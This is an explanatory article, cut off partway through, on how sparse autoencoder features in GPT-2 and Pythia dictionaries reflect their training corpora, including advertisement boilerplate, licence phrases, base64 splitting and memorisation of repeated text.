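# Training-corpus-specific features in sparse autoencoder dictionaries

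## Background: sparse autoencoders, GPT-2, Pythia and their training text

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to reconstruct a language model's internal activity, with only a few of the SAE's many units active at a time. Each unit is called a "feature", and the full set is a "dictionary". Ideally, a feature stands for one thing the model represents, such as a topic, a point of grammar or a kind of document. In the public dictionaries for two older model families, OpenAI's GPT-2 and EleutherAI's Pythia, many features track recurring patterns in the training text, including the "Continue reading" line under a news story, the licence at the top of a source file and the format of a journal citation.

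One such feature belongs to a dictionary for GPT-2 small. Neuronpedia, a public website with a page for each feature of many dictionaries, lists it as number 45 at layer 9, with the machine-written label "advertisements within the text". The feature is active on 0.037% of tokens (words or pieces of words). When active, it raises the model's scores for "advertisement", "Continue", "RELATED", "VIDEOS" and "Featured" as the next token. These words interrupt an article when a program copies the whole news page, including its ad labels and links.

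This feature may be one that any good language model learns, since running text is full of interruptions. Or it may exist only because OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages scraped in a particular way, and an equally capable model trained on books would have no such feature. The same question applies to every feature in the dictionary, and the answer determines whether the dictionary is evidence about language models in general or about one training corpus.

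### From text to features

A language model works on tokens. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, gave GPT-2 a vocabulary of 50,257 of them, starting from the 256 possible byte values and merging strings that often occur together. A common word gets a token to itself, while a rare character may fall into fragments. (Pieces of Chinese or Japanese characters turn up among the tokens that the advertisement feature raises, for no evident reason.)

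GPT-2 small has 12 layers. Between layers, it carries a list of 768 numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer takes this list as input and adds its output to it. The list at one token and one layer is called an activation, written $x$ below. The model uses the final activation to compute a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary as a possible next token.

Individual neurons are poor objects of study because a single neuron can respond to unrelated inputs. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small model that is active on a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Their proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, a particular combination of neurons. This works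 only if few features are present at once, because otherwise the overlapping directions would interfere. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to recover those directions from the activations alone.

It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation into a list of feature activations $f$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a matrix with one row per feature, the $b$ terms are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each row acts as a detector, and the feature is active when $x$ points far enough along that row to overcome the offset. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

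$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

The vector $d_i$, of length one, is the direction of feature $i$ in the model's activation space. So a feature consists of a rule for when it is active and a direction that it contributes when it is. Training adjusts both to reduce a loss, averaged over a large body of text:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty on the total amount of activation, weighted by the constant $\lambda$. As Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, fixing the length of the directions prevents training from reducing the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to match, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

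Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the penalty with a count. Their encoder keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero:

$$f = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

The loss is then the reconstruction error alone. This removes a side effect of the older penalty, which shrinks every positive activation toward zero. It also makes features compete, since a feature just below the cutoff counts as inactive. Li (2026) builds on this point in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*.

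Training keeps a feature if it helps reconstruct activations on whatever text the researchers ran through the model. Neither version of the loss includes a term for meaning or for how the model later uses the activation.

The advertisement feature comes from a set of 12 dictionaries that Bloom (2024) released in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. Each has 24,576 features, 32 for every number in the activation. At layer 9, an average token activates about 71 features. The layer 9 reconstruction is good but imperfect, since GPT-2's average prediction loss rose from 3.3 to 3.45 when Bloom used it in place of the real activation. The public TopK dictionaries for Pythia-70M are sparser, with 16 of 32,768 features active per token.

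Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models are really made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. However, they read the recurrence of similar features across different models as a sign that features have some existence beyond any single model.

### Reading a feature

Most people first see a feature through its example passages. Neuronpedia runs a sample of text through the model and the sparse autoencoder (24,576 passages of 128 tokens each for Bloom's dictionaries) and displays the passages that activate the feature most strongly. Bloom warns that such examples "can be very misleading", and *Announcing Neuronpedia* makes the same point, so the site lets visitors test a feature on their own text.

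The usual mistake in interpreting a feature is to describe it too broadly. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The explanation "the word stop" scores high on a common automated test because it covers every case in which the feature is active, even though it also covers many in which the feature is inactive. This kind of error matters a lot when judging whether a feature tracks advertising in general or one newspaper's page template.

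Activation frequency is the share of tokens on which a feature is active. Bloom found that in a healthy dictionary most features are active on between one token in 100,000 and one in 1,000, and that features active on more than one token in 100 are generally hard to interpret. The advertisement feature, at one token in 2,700, is within that typical range. Neuronpedia lists a "Continue reading" feature at layer 4 as active on 0.007% of tokens, or about one in 14,000, which makes it about five times rarer. These frequencies depend on the text as much as on the feature, and both would presumably be close to zero in nineteenth-century novels.

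A feature's logit weights are computed by multiplying its direction by the matrix that turns final activations into logits. They measure the feature's direct effect on the logit of each possible next token and exclude any effect it has through later layers. For early layers they are often useless. Neuronpedia labels one layer 2 feature of a Pythia model "blocks of license or copyright information", yet the tokens it raises most are stray symbols and fragments. Even in later layers, the weights describe the next token, which may look nothing like the text that activates the feature. For example, a GPT-2 feature at layer 8 for "copyrights and reserved rights statements" has no form of the word "copyright" among the ten tokens it raises most. Neuronpedia's list instead includes "Tags", "Comments" and strings of dashes, which is roughly what one would expect below the copyright line of a scraped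 blog post.

Removing a feature and running the rest of the model measures the feature's effect more fully. Cunningham and colleagues removed a Pythia feature that is active on apostrophes, and this lowered the model's score for "s", the token that completes "let's" and most possessives, more than the score for any other token.

According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, the site labels a feature by showing its top examples to a model such as GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4 and asking for an explanation. Researchers can grade an explanation by giving it to a language model, asking the model to predict the feature's activations on other passages, and correlating the predictions with the real values. Cunningham and colleagues graded explanations for the first five features in one dictionary this way, and the scores ranged from −0.11 to 0.57. The label "legal terms and court case references" scored only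 0.19, although it looks like an obvious trace of a corpus full of court opinions.

EleutherAI, the research group that built Pythia, estimated that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features with an open model would cost about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods, and reported that the explanations resemble those people write. But two models can label the same feature differently. One labelled the advertisement feature "advertisements within the text", and another labelled it "instances of advertisement or promotional content". A glowing product review would fit only the second label. The feature's logit weights, which include "RELATED" and "VIDEOS", support the first.

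### WebText and its reconstruction

Radford and colleagues built GPT-2's training text, WebText, by following every outbound link on Reddit that had earned at least three karma (net approval from users), which they took as a rough sign that people had found the page worth reading. The 45 million links, none later than December 2017, yielded slightly more than 8 million documents and 40 GB of text after cleaning and deduplication. The researchers removed all Wikipedia pages because so many test sets draw on Wikipedia. They extracted the text from each page with two programs, Dragnet and Newspaper, and anything these programs left in became part of the text GPT-2 was trained to predict.

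OpenAI never released WebText. Outsiders have a list of its 1,000 most common web domains, which Hugging Face's *GPT-2* page links to, and a sample of 250,000 documents from the WebText test set, which OpenAI published alongside text generated by GPT-2. They can use the sample to estimate how often a string such as "Advertisement" occurs in WebText, but they can't count it in the full corpus, as Radford and colleagues did when they found only 26 occurrences of "<UNK>" in 40 billion bytes.

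Researchers therefore rely on a reconstruction. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen repeated the Reddit-based collection method and published the result as OpenWebText. The corpus contains 8,013,769 documents, according to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*. The original cleaning rules were secret, so Gokaslan and Cohen devised their own. They kept only English pages and dropped any document with fewer than 128 tokens. They also compared documents by their overlapping five-word sequences and removed those with a similarity above 0.5, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Open Web Text Corpus* (2021) page.

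WebText and OpenWebText are close in size and origin, but they may differ in the leftover page text they contain, such as a stray "Advertisement" or "RELATED VIDEOS" in the middle of an article. The choice of extractor can affect whether such text remains, and OpenWebText used Newspaper alone, while WebText combined it with Dragnet. Bloom trained the GPT-2 dictionaries on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, and Neuronpedia also draws its example passages from that corpus. A frequency measured on OpenWebText is therefore a proxy for the frequency in WebText, on which GPT-2 was trained.

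### The Pile and the two sets of Pythia models

Pythia's training text, the Pile, is public. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) combined 22 sources into this 825 GiB corpus, with the stated aim of offering more variety than web scrapes. They gave more weight to the sources they considered better by repeating them, so one pass over the corpus includes three passes over Wikipedia and two over PubMed Central.

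| Component | Share of bytes | Passes | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC | 18.11% | 1.0 | Filtered web pages from Common Crawl |
| PubMed Central | 14.40% | 2.0 | Full biomedical articles |
| Books3 | 12.07% | 1.5 | Fiction and non-fiction books |
| OpenWebText2 | 10.01% | 2.0 | Web pages linked from Reddit, up to 2020 |
| ArXiv | 8.96% | 2.0 | Scientific preprints in LaTeX |
| GitHub | 7.59% | 1.0 | Open-source code |
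| FreeLaw | 6.12% | 1.5 | US court opinions |
| Stack Exchange | 5.13% | 2.0 | Questions and answers |
| USPTO Backgrounds | 3.65% | 2.0 | Background sections of US patents |
| PubMed Abstracts | 3.07% | 2.0 | Biomedical abstracts |
| Gutenberg (PG-19) | 2.17% | 2.5 | Books from before 1919 |
| OpenSubtitles | 1.55% | 1.5 | Film and television subtitles |
| Wikipedia (English) | 1.53% | 3.0 | Encyclopedia articles |
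| DM Mathematics | 1.24% | 2.0 | Mathematics problems |
| Ubuntu IRC | 0.88% | 2.0 | Technical chat logs |
| BookCorpus2 | 0.75% | 1.5 | Books by unpublished authors |
| EuroParl | 0.73% | 2.0 | European Parliament proceedings in 21 languages |
| HackerNews | 0.62% | 2.0 | Comment threads |
| YoutubeSubtitles | 0.60% | 2.0 | Human-written captions |
| PhilPapers | 0.38% | 2.0 | Philosophy papers |
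| NIH ExPorter | 0.30% | 2.0 | Grant abstracts |
| Enron Emails | 0.14% | 2.0 | Company email |

More than a sixth of the Pile is biomedical writing, and about another sixth is code, court opinions and patents. These subsets are the obvious place to look for the origin of a Pythia feature for journal citations or legal boilerplate. The Pile differs from WebText, GPT-2's training corpus, but the two overlap because a tenth of the Pile is OpenWebText2, a larger successor to WebText that was also built from pages linked on Reddit. GPT-2 and Pythia share a good deal of web text, and a feature that appears in both may come from that shared text.

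Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the Pile. The smallest, Pythia-70M, has 6 layers and activations of 512 numbers. They then trained all eight sizes again on a deduplicated Pile, which was cut to about 207 billion tokens by removing near-identical documents. The names of these models end in "-deduped". Both sets trained for about 300 billion tokens, which is roughly one and a half passes through the deduplicated Pile and slightly less than one pass through the original.

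This pairing is useful because the two sets of models differ in how often documents repeat in their training text but share the same architecture and amount of training. Biderman and colleagues also found no clear benefit from deduplication on language modelling, so a feature that exists in only one set is hard to attribute to a difference in skill. The pairing cannot show what happens to a model that never sees a court opinion, because both versions of the training text contain all 22 sources. It also cannot compare repetition with no repetition, because the deduplicated models make an extra half pass through their text.

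*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) describes how EleutherAI packed the shuffled documents end to end into sequences of 2,049 tokens, with no marker between documents. This affected what the Pythia models learned, because a patent could be followed directly by a chat log in the same sequence, and the model could still use the patent's text when predicting the log.

### Why researchers still use these models

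Bloom chose GPT-2 small because many people had already studied it, and described it as having a "prototypical object of study" property. It also requires little compute, and training one of Bloom's dictionaries took about three hours. Biderman and colleagues designed Pythia for research after finding no existing family of models that combined public data, a known training order and a consistent design across sizes. They saved 154 checkpoints of each model during training and released tools that reproduce the exact contents of every training batch, so researchers can establish which text a model had been trained on by a given step.

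Ready-made dictionaries also encourage researchers to keep using GPT-2 and Pythia. Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page lists releases from OpenAI, Bloom, Apollo Research and others going back to December 2023, and it gained new entries in November 2026. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, from September 2026, used a public dictionary for Pythia-70M-deduped but had to train one for Mamba-130M, a model of a different design, because no robust public dictionary existed at the right depth.

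Other work from the autumn of 2026 studies the old models alongside newer ones. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, which have about 32,000 features with 32 active at a time, as well as dictionaries for Gemma and Llama models. Li uses five pairs of public TopK dictionaries, all for Pythia models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains new dictionaries on GPT-2, four Pythia models, and Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, by default with 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Wikipedia is an odd choice for GPT-2, since Radford and colleagues removed every Wikipedia page from its training corpus. The resulting dictionary describes how GPT-2 handles a kind of document it hardly ever saw in training. That may be adequate for the paper's purpose, but it would be a poor way to look for traces of WebText.

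### What makes a feature corpus-specific

A feature is corpus-specific if an equally capable model would not have it after training on a corpus that either lacked a particular kind of text or did not over-represent it. This definition is counterfactual, and in most cases nobody has trained the model it refers to.

Biderman and colleagues retrained the last 7% and the last 21% of several Pythia runs after changing most of the pronouns in the text to feminine forms, and the models' gender bias fell on the targeted benchmark. They measured behaviour rather than features, but their design is the right one for testing the effect of training text, because it changes one property of the text and holds everything else fixed.

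The models must be "equally capable" because a small or half-trained model lacks many features that a better one has, for reasons that may have nothing to do with its corpus. Size and training time can also affect how much the corpus matters. Biderman and colleagues found that in Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, accuracy on a task began to correlate with the frequency of the relevant terms in the training text, but only after 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training. The correlation was largely absent in smaller models.

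Corpus-specificity is also a matter of degree, since a different corpus may blur a feature or merge it with a neighbour without removing it. It depends, too, on which other corpus is used for comparison. The advertisement feature would probably not exist if OpenAI had used a stricter text extractor, but it probably would if OpenAI had used a different scrape of the same news sites with the same leftover page text.

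With that in mind, candidate features fall into four classes.

1. **Structure of the text that even an untrained network passes on.** A network with random weights still turns different tokens into different vectors, so a dictionary trained on its activations can contain a feature for a single token although the network has learned nothing. Bloom's layer 2 feature for "c", the piece left over when the tokenizer splits certain words that begin with that letter, is a candidate.

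2. **A feature the model learned because its corpus held much of one kind of text.** The advertisement feature looks like this. It raises the words that tend to come next on a scraped news page, a regularity that a network has to learn, and a corpus of novels would offer nothing to learn it from.

3. **A general concept whose fineness of detail the corpus set.** Many models presumably represent legal permission somehow. In one layer of Pythia-70M-deduped, Neuronpedia has a page for a feature on the identifiers of software licences, another page for references to licences and a third for the permissions and conditions inside them. A corpus with less code might have produced one feature in place of three. So might a smaller dictionary, which makes the corpus only one of the suspects.

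4. **A general feature, found across capable models whose corpora differ widely.** Cunningham and colleagues describe a Pythia feature that is active on text inside parentheses and predicts the closing one. Parentheses close in patents, novels and chat logs alike, so it would be surprising if this depended on the Pile.

These are guesses based on labels, logit weights and common sense, and the opening example shows how little such evidence settles. GPT-2 may have learned the whole concept of an advertisement break from WebText, which would put the feature in class 2. Or a model trained on almost any text may learn that passages get interrupted, with WebText's news pages supplying only the vocabulary, which would put the feature in class 3. We would expect to see "Continue", "RELATED" and "VIDEOS" in either case.

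## Why common and repeated text gets its own features

One of Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries has a feature for the phrase "Continue reading". The main reason is that the model and the dictionary each learn by reducing an error averaged over tokens. Frequent text, even a trivial phrase like this one, contributes more to that average than rare text does.

### The frequency argument

Suppose a pattern covers a share $p$ of the tokens in a corpus, and representing it lowers a network's error by $e$ on each of them. The average loss then falls by about $p \times e$.

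In a language model, $e$ is the improvement in predicting the next token. Room is limited because overlapping directions interfere with one another, so training tends to favour the patterns with the largest products of $p$ and $e$. Repetition raises $p$. If a corpus contains $r$ copies of a document instead of one, every pattern peculiar to that document becomes $r$ times as frequent.

In a dictionary, $e$ is the drop in reconstruction error, less any sparsity penalty that the feature adds, and the limit is the number of features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, make this version of the argument exact. They assume that each unit of the dictionary responds to only one pattern in the activations, and that the patterns lie at right angles to each other. The expected loss is then

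$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}] = \sum_i p_i \, L_i(n_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the frequency of pattern $i$, $n_i$ is the number of units the dictionary devotes to it, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss that remains when the pattern is present. In the simplest case, a pattern costs 1 without a unit and $\lambda$ with one. Every pattern then offers the same saving, $1-\lambda$, so the best dictionary of $N$ units covers the $N$ most frequent patterns, and a larger dictionary adds further ones in falling order of frequency. The paper points out that this mirrors an existing theory of how language models themselves improve with size. Real patterns do overlap, as the paper acknowledges, so the ordering is only approximate.

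When features save different amounts of loss per token, training favors the one with the largest product of that saving and the number of tokens it applies to. Suppose a corpus of one billion tokens contains a 40-token cookie notice and 20,000 tokens at which it helps to represent that somebody has broken a promise. The notice is ordinary English and fairly predictable anyway, so a feature for it saves only 0.5 units of loss per token, while the broken-promise feature saves 2.

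| Candidate feature | Tokens covered | $p$ | $e$ | $p \times e$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie notice, 1 copy | 40 | 0.00000004 | 0.5 | 0.00000002 |
| Cookie notice, 5,000 copies | 200,000 | 0.0002 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| Broken promises | 20,000 | 0.00002 | 2 | 0.00004 |

If the dictionary has room for one more feature and the notice appears only once in the corpus, the feature will go to the concept. At 2,000 copies, a feature for the notice is worth as much as one for the concept, and at 5,000 it is worth two and a half times as much. Deduplicating the corpus would reverse this result, which makes the later comparison of Pythia models trained with and without deduplication relevant.

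The example is simplified in that it ignores how $e$ depends on what the network already represents. A dictionary that already has a good feature for website notices in general would gain less from adding a feature for this specific notice.

Two corpora affect which features a dictionary learns. The model's corpus determines what the model learns, while the dictionary's corpus, the text that researchers run through the trained model, determines which activations the dictionary has to reconstruct. If a notice is common in the model's corpus but absent from the dictionary's, the dictionary will probably have no feature for it, even if the model can recite it. If the notice is common only in the dictionary's corpus, the model still turns each copy into a similar series of activations. The dictionary can then reduce its loss by assigning them a direction, even though the model learned nothing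 about the notice in training.

### How rare a concept can be and still get a feature

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) measured how a concept's frequency relates to dictionary size. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. To check whether a dictionary had a feature for a concept, they gave the model a prompt naming the concept, took the five most active features on the last token, and had Claude write an explanation of each. A person then judged whether any of the explanations singled out the concept.

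They did this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category, and compared the results with how often each name occurred in text similar to the dictionary's corpus. Elements that the text mentions often almost always had a feature, and elements it rarely mentions did not. In all three dictionaries, the chance of a feature passed 50% at a frequency slightly below

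$$\frac{1}{\text{number of alive features}}$$

The largest dictionary had only about 12 million alive features (those active at least occasionally), so the threshold for a concept to get its own feature was a little below one mention in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion alive features.

The rule fits what Michaud and colleagues derived. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, by which the $n$th most common item is about $1/n$ as frequent as the most common. A dictionary that covers the $N$ most common concepts would therefore include concepts with frequencies as low as the order of $1/N$. Templeton and colleagues offer this connection only as speculation.

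For one of Bloom's dictionaries, which has 24,576 features, the rule would put the threshold near one mention in 25,000 tokens. WebText documents average somewhat more than 1,000 tokens, so a notice that appears on roughly one page in twenty would have an even chance of getting a feature. This is a long extrapolation, because the rule comes from a different model and from dictionaries more than 40 times larger. Still, it suggests that boilerplate can get a feature in a small dictionary without appearing on every page, while many people, places and ideas are too rare to get one.

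A missing feature is only weak evidence that the model lacks the corresponding information. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Combinations of other features may represent the rest. They give the example of New York City, which features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify.

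A more serious limitation for tracing features to a corpus is that the text used for the dictionaries closely resembled Claude's own training text. Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether frequency in the dictionary text or frequency in Claude's training text mattered.

Later experiments show that training a dictionary is enough to produce a bias towards common patterns, even without a language model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on artificial activations of 100 numbers each, generated from 3,200 known directions with about 20 present at a time. When they gave the directions very uneven frequencies, as in real text, a TopK dictionary recovered 43% of them and three other designs recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequent.

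When all the directions were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three designs recovered almost none. Uneven frequency therefore accounts for most of TopK's failures, while the other designs have some further fault. All four explained about 71% of the variance in the uneven data, so a fairly good reconstruction score doesn't show that a dictionary has found the rare patterns.

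Rare patterns are worth less and are also slower to learn. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging over inputs multiplies the update to a feature's direction by the feature's frequency. Under simplified assumptions, if 16,384 features follow Zipf's law, plain gradient descent takes at least 16,384 times as long to correct the slowest direction as the fastest. For Adam, the optimizer that most SAE researchers use, the bound is the square root of that number, 128. The paper's training method divides out the frequency, and on artificial data it detected the rarest quarter of features better than the standard methods did. Some gaps in existing dictionaries may therefore come from the training procedure, and a better procedure could fill them without adding features or changing the training text.

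The effect also occurs in vision models. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that one vision model's dictionary has no proper match for birds with purple underparts, and attributes this to the very small number of such birds in the photographs. Some researchers now design their tests on the expectation that dictionaries learn common features first. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trains dictionaries of 4,096 features on artificial data with 16,384 true features, and assumes that they learn roughly the first 4,096. The data come from *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which by default makes each feature rarer than the one before it.

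### One kind of text, many features

A common pattern can also take up many features. The best-documented case is base64, which encodes arbitrary data, such as an image or an encryption key, as text made of 64 characters (upper- and lower-case letters, digits, + and /). Base64 text looks random and is common in web pages and source files.

Bricken and colleagues found base64 features in a one-layer language model they had trained on 100 billion tokens of the Pile. They made several dictionaries for the same 512 neurons, also using text from the Pile. The dictionary with 512 features had one for base64, which was apparently active on every token of base64 strings. The dictionary with 4,096 features had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. They call this feature splitting.

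The three features at the middle size at first looked like a mistake because they all raised the scores of mostly the same random-looking tokens, such as "zf" and "mF". One turned out to be active mainly on letters and another on digits. Digits get a separate feature because the tokenizer merges neighbouring digits, so "89" becomes one token and never an "8" followed by a "9". If "8" is a token by itself in a base64 string, the next character is therefore not a digit, which helps predict the next token even when the string is completely random. A co-author, posting as thebasepoint (2023), reported that the logit weights of the letter and digit features agree closely except on the ten digit tokens, whose scores the digit feature lowers.

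The third feature was active on some base64 strings and not on others, with no obvious rule. Brian Chen, another co-author, noticed that it was strongly active on "ICAg". Base64 writes every three bytes of data as four characters, and three spaces become "ICAg". Chen then decoded the feature's examples. According to thebasepoint, every one decoded cleanly into plain text, usually code. The feature distinguishes strings that encode ASCII text (ordinary English letters, digits and punctuation) from strings that encode other data. None of the top examples for the letter and digit features decoded cleanly into text.

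A feature for base64 in general may well appear across models trained on web text. Anthropic researchers had earlier found a base64 neuron in models with a different design and somewhat different training data. The finer features seem to depend more on the particular tokenizer, corpus and dictionary size. If the tokenizer gave each digit its own token, one digit could follow another, and the clue behind the digit feature would disappear. If the base64 in the corpus encoded only images, the ASCII feature would have nothing to detect. Neither feature exists in the 512-feature dictionary, although the model and corpus are the same. Comparing the number of base64 features in two dictionaries therefore reveals little about their corpora unless the tokenizers and dictionary sizes match.

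Features for ordinary concepts also split. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest. Larger dictionaries also add features for concepts that the smaller ones lack. One example is a group of earthquake features with no counterpart among the nearest features in the smallest dictionary.

Features split partly because of the sparsity penalty. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* reports that the finer features in a larger dictionary carry much the same information as the coarse ones they replace, and that their main benefit is a lower penalty. For example, suppose the activation on a base64 digit is $g + h$, where $g$ is a direction common to all base64 text, $h$ is a direction for digits, and the two are perpendicular unit vectors. A dictionary with separate features for $g$ and $h$ needs a total activation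 of 2 to reconstruct it. A dictionary with one feature pointing along $g + h$ needs only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4, to reconstruct it equally well. In a TopK dictionary, the combined feature uses one of the $k$ active places instead of two. A "digit in base64" feature can therefore appear in the dictionary even if the model represents only "digit" and "base64".

Bricken and colleagues think that the model also makes some of these finer distinctions. One of their larger dictionaries has over a hundred features that are active mainly on "the", each in a different context. If a model represented "the" and "physics" separately, its prediction would be the sum of the words that tend to follow "the" and the words that are common in physics. A single direction for "the" in physics allows a sharper prediction. Their evidence is suggestive. A feature for "the" in machine-learning text makes "dataset"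 and "classifier" more likely, whereas the broader feature for "the" in mathematical prose makes "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. Both explanations are probably partly right, and we cannot distinguish them by counting split features.

In theory, splitting could go much further. A pattern that varies continuously, such as position on a circle, does not divide into a set number of directions, so a dictionary can keep reducing its loss by using more units to cover it. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a single very common pattern of this kind took up so many units that a dictionary of 100 million units learned only 3 million patterns. They leave open whether real dictionaries behave this way. When they trained small dictionaries on continuous patterns that also varied in strength, which may be closer to real activations, the benefit of extra units levelled off early.

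### A memorised licence phrase

The finest splitting produces features for particular strings of words. Many software licences disclaim any warranty of "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE", and programmers paste the disclaimer at the top of many files. In the same one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues found a series of features that together complete this phrase. Each feature is active at one point in the phrase and raises the score of the next token. Once that token is in the text, it activates the next feature.

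The features form a chain only through the text. None of them acts on another inside the model, which has just one layer, and training never required them to work together. Bricken and colleagues describe similar loops for HTML tags and for capitalised variable names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE, but those loops can produce endless different strings, whereas the licence chain produces only one.

The chain is visible only in dictionaries with many features. This fits the frequency argument, since each step of one phrase is much rarer than legal prose as a whole. Bricken and colleagues were surprised to find anything so narrow in a model with 512 neurons. They call the memorisation "apparent", and infer from the phrase's use in popular licences that the model had probably seen it many times. They did not count the copies or retrain the model without them. The phrase is still one of the clearest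 candidates for a corpus-specific feature, because it is hard to see how a model could learn this exact wording from text that did not contain it. Bricken and colleagues expected some features to be "very likely idiosyncratic to the dataset", meaning the Pile.

### Memorisation in superposition

A model with 512 neurons has too few to use a separate one for every phrase it memorises. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) propose in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* that memorised phrases can share neurons through superposition. Superposition suits things that rarely occur together, and two memorised passages never occur at the same place in a text, so whole training examples are ideal candidates for it.

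They tested the idea in a network small enough to draw. Each artificial example $x$ was a list of 10,000 numbers, of which about ten were non-zero, scaled to length one. The network compressed the list to two numbers and then tried to restore it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

With unlimited examples, the best such a network can do is represent about five of the 10,000 inputs, arranged as a pentagon in the two-dimensional space, and ignore the rest. With a small training set, it stores the training examples instead of the inputs they consist of. The examples form a polygon with one corner for each, while the directions for the inputs look like a meaningless scatter. With a training set of intermediate size, the network does worse on new examples than at either extreme.

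Henighan and colleagues published their paper with two additional experiments by Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher. In the first, networks switched to general features once the training set contained each input roughly ten times, but the pattern was less clean in networks with more than two dimensions.

In the second experiment, Jermyn tested the effect of repetition by using 30,000 examples, enough for a network to learn the usual five general features, and including one example five times. The network then learned four general features and one feature for the repeated example. Two or three copies had no such effect.

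The $p \times e$ rule gives about the right answer here. In the paper's set-up, each input is non-zero in about 30 of 30,000 examples and makes up about a tenth of an example's squared length, so representing it is worth about 3 units. Storing a whole example is worth up to 1 unit per copy, so it is worth more than a general feature at five copies, about the same at three, and less at two. This arithmetic is rough because some inputs will by chance occur more often than others, but the experiment shows the same effect in a real network as the cookie notice showed in the invented one.

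Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), a short follow-up, used better training and found that the confusing middle range was largely a failure of optimization. Memorising still gave the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples, beyond which general features suddenly did better. From about 1,000 examples upwards, the networks began to memorise clusters of related examples that shared some of their inputs. These clusters seem closer to boilerplate, since two copies of a licence often differ in the year and the copyright holder, and a model could store what they have in common as one item. The update concerns toy networks that reconstruct lists of numbers and do not predict text, and Anthropic asked readers to treat it like preliminary results shown at a lab meeting.

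One possible example of the effect in a large model comes from *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, by the interpretability company Goodfire. It describes a dictionary trained entirely on chat data for a model with 70 billion parameters, and maps the features so that similar directions lie close together. Features for formatting tokens and for repeated parts of chats, such as the line stating the model's knowledge cutoff date, appeared as isolated points or small clusters away from most other features.

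Goodfire offers two explanations. The first is that special tokens, such as the marker that begins a text, often produce unusually large activations, which might push their features away from the others. The second is that the model and the dictionary may have memorised text that every chat repeats, in the way Henighan and colleagues describe. The first explanation fits the formatting tokens better than the cutoff date, which is ordinary text. Goodfire tested neither, and a flat map of a space with thousands of dimensions is weak evidence about distance. Even if memorisation is the cause, the map doesn't show whether it happened in Llama or in the dictionary, because a feature for a line present in every chat would be useful to the dictionary regardless of what Llama had learned.

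## Finding candidate features

One way to look for corpus-specific features is to find text that repeats unusually often in the corpus and check which features are active on it. Another is to go through the dictionary and measure which kinds of text each feature is most active on.

### Starting from the corpus

The search for candidate features can sensibly begin with repeated text, because language models retain so much of it. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* that models generate a sequence that appears ten times in their training text about 1,000 times as often as one that appears once.

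In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) counted repeated documents in ten corpora, including OpenWebText and the Pile, by hashing each document and looking for repeated hashes. OpenWebText had no exact duplicates. In the Pile, 138.7 million of 210.6 million documents (66%) had at least one identical copy.

The Pile contains 64.6 million distinct texts that appear more than once, with an average of 2.1 copies each, so most are probably deliberate repeats of favoured sources. Accidental repetition is easier to see among the most-copied texts. The most common is a tiny settings file generated by Xcode, Apple's programming tool, with 3,775 copies.

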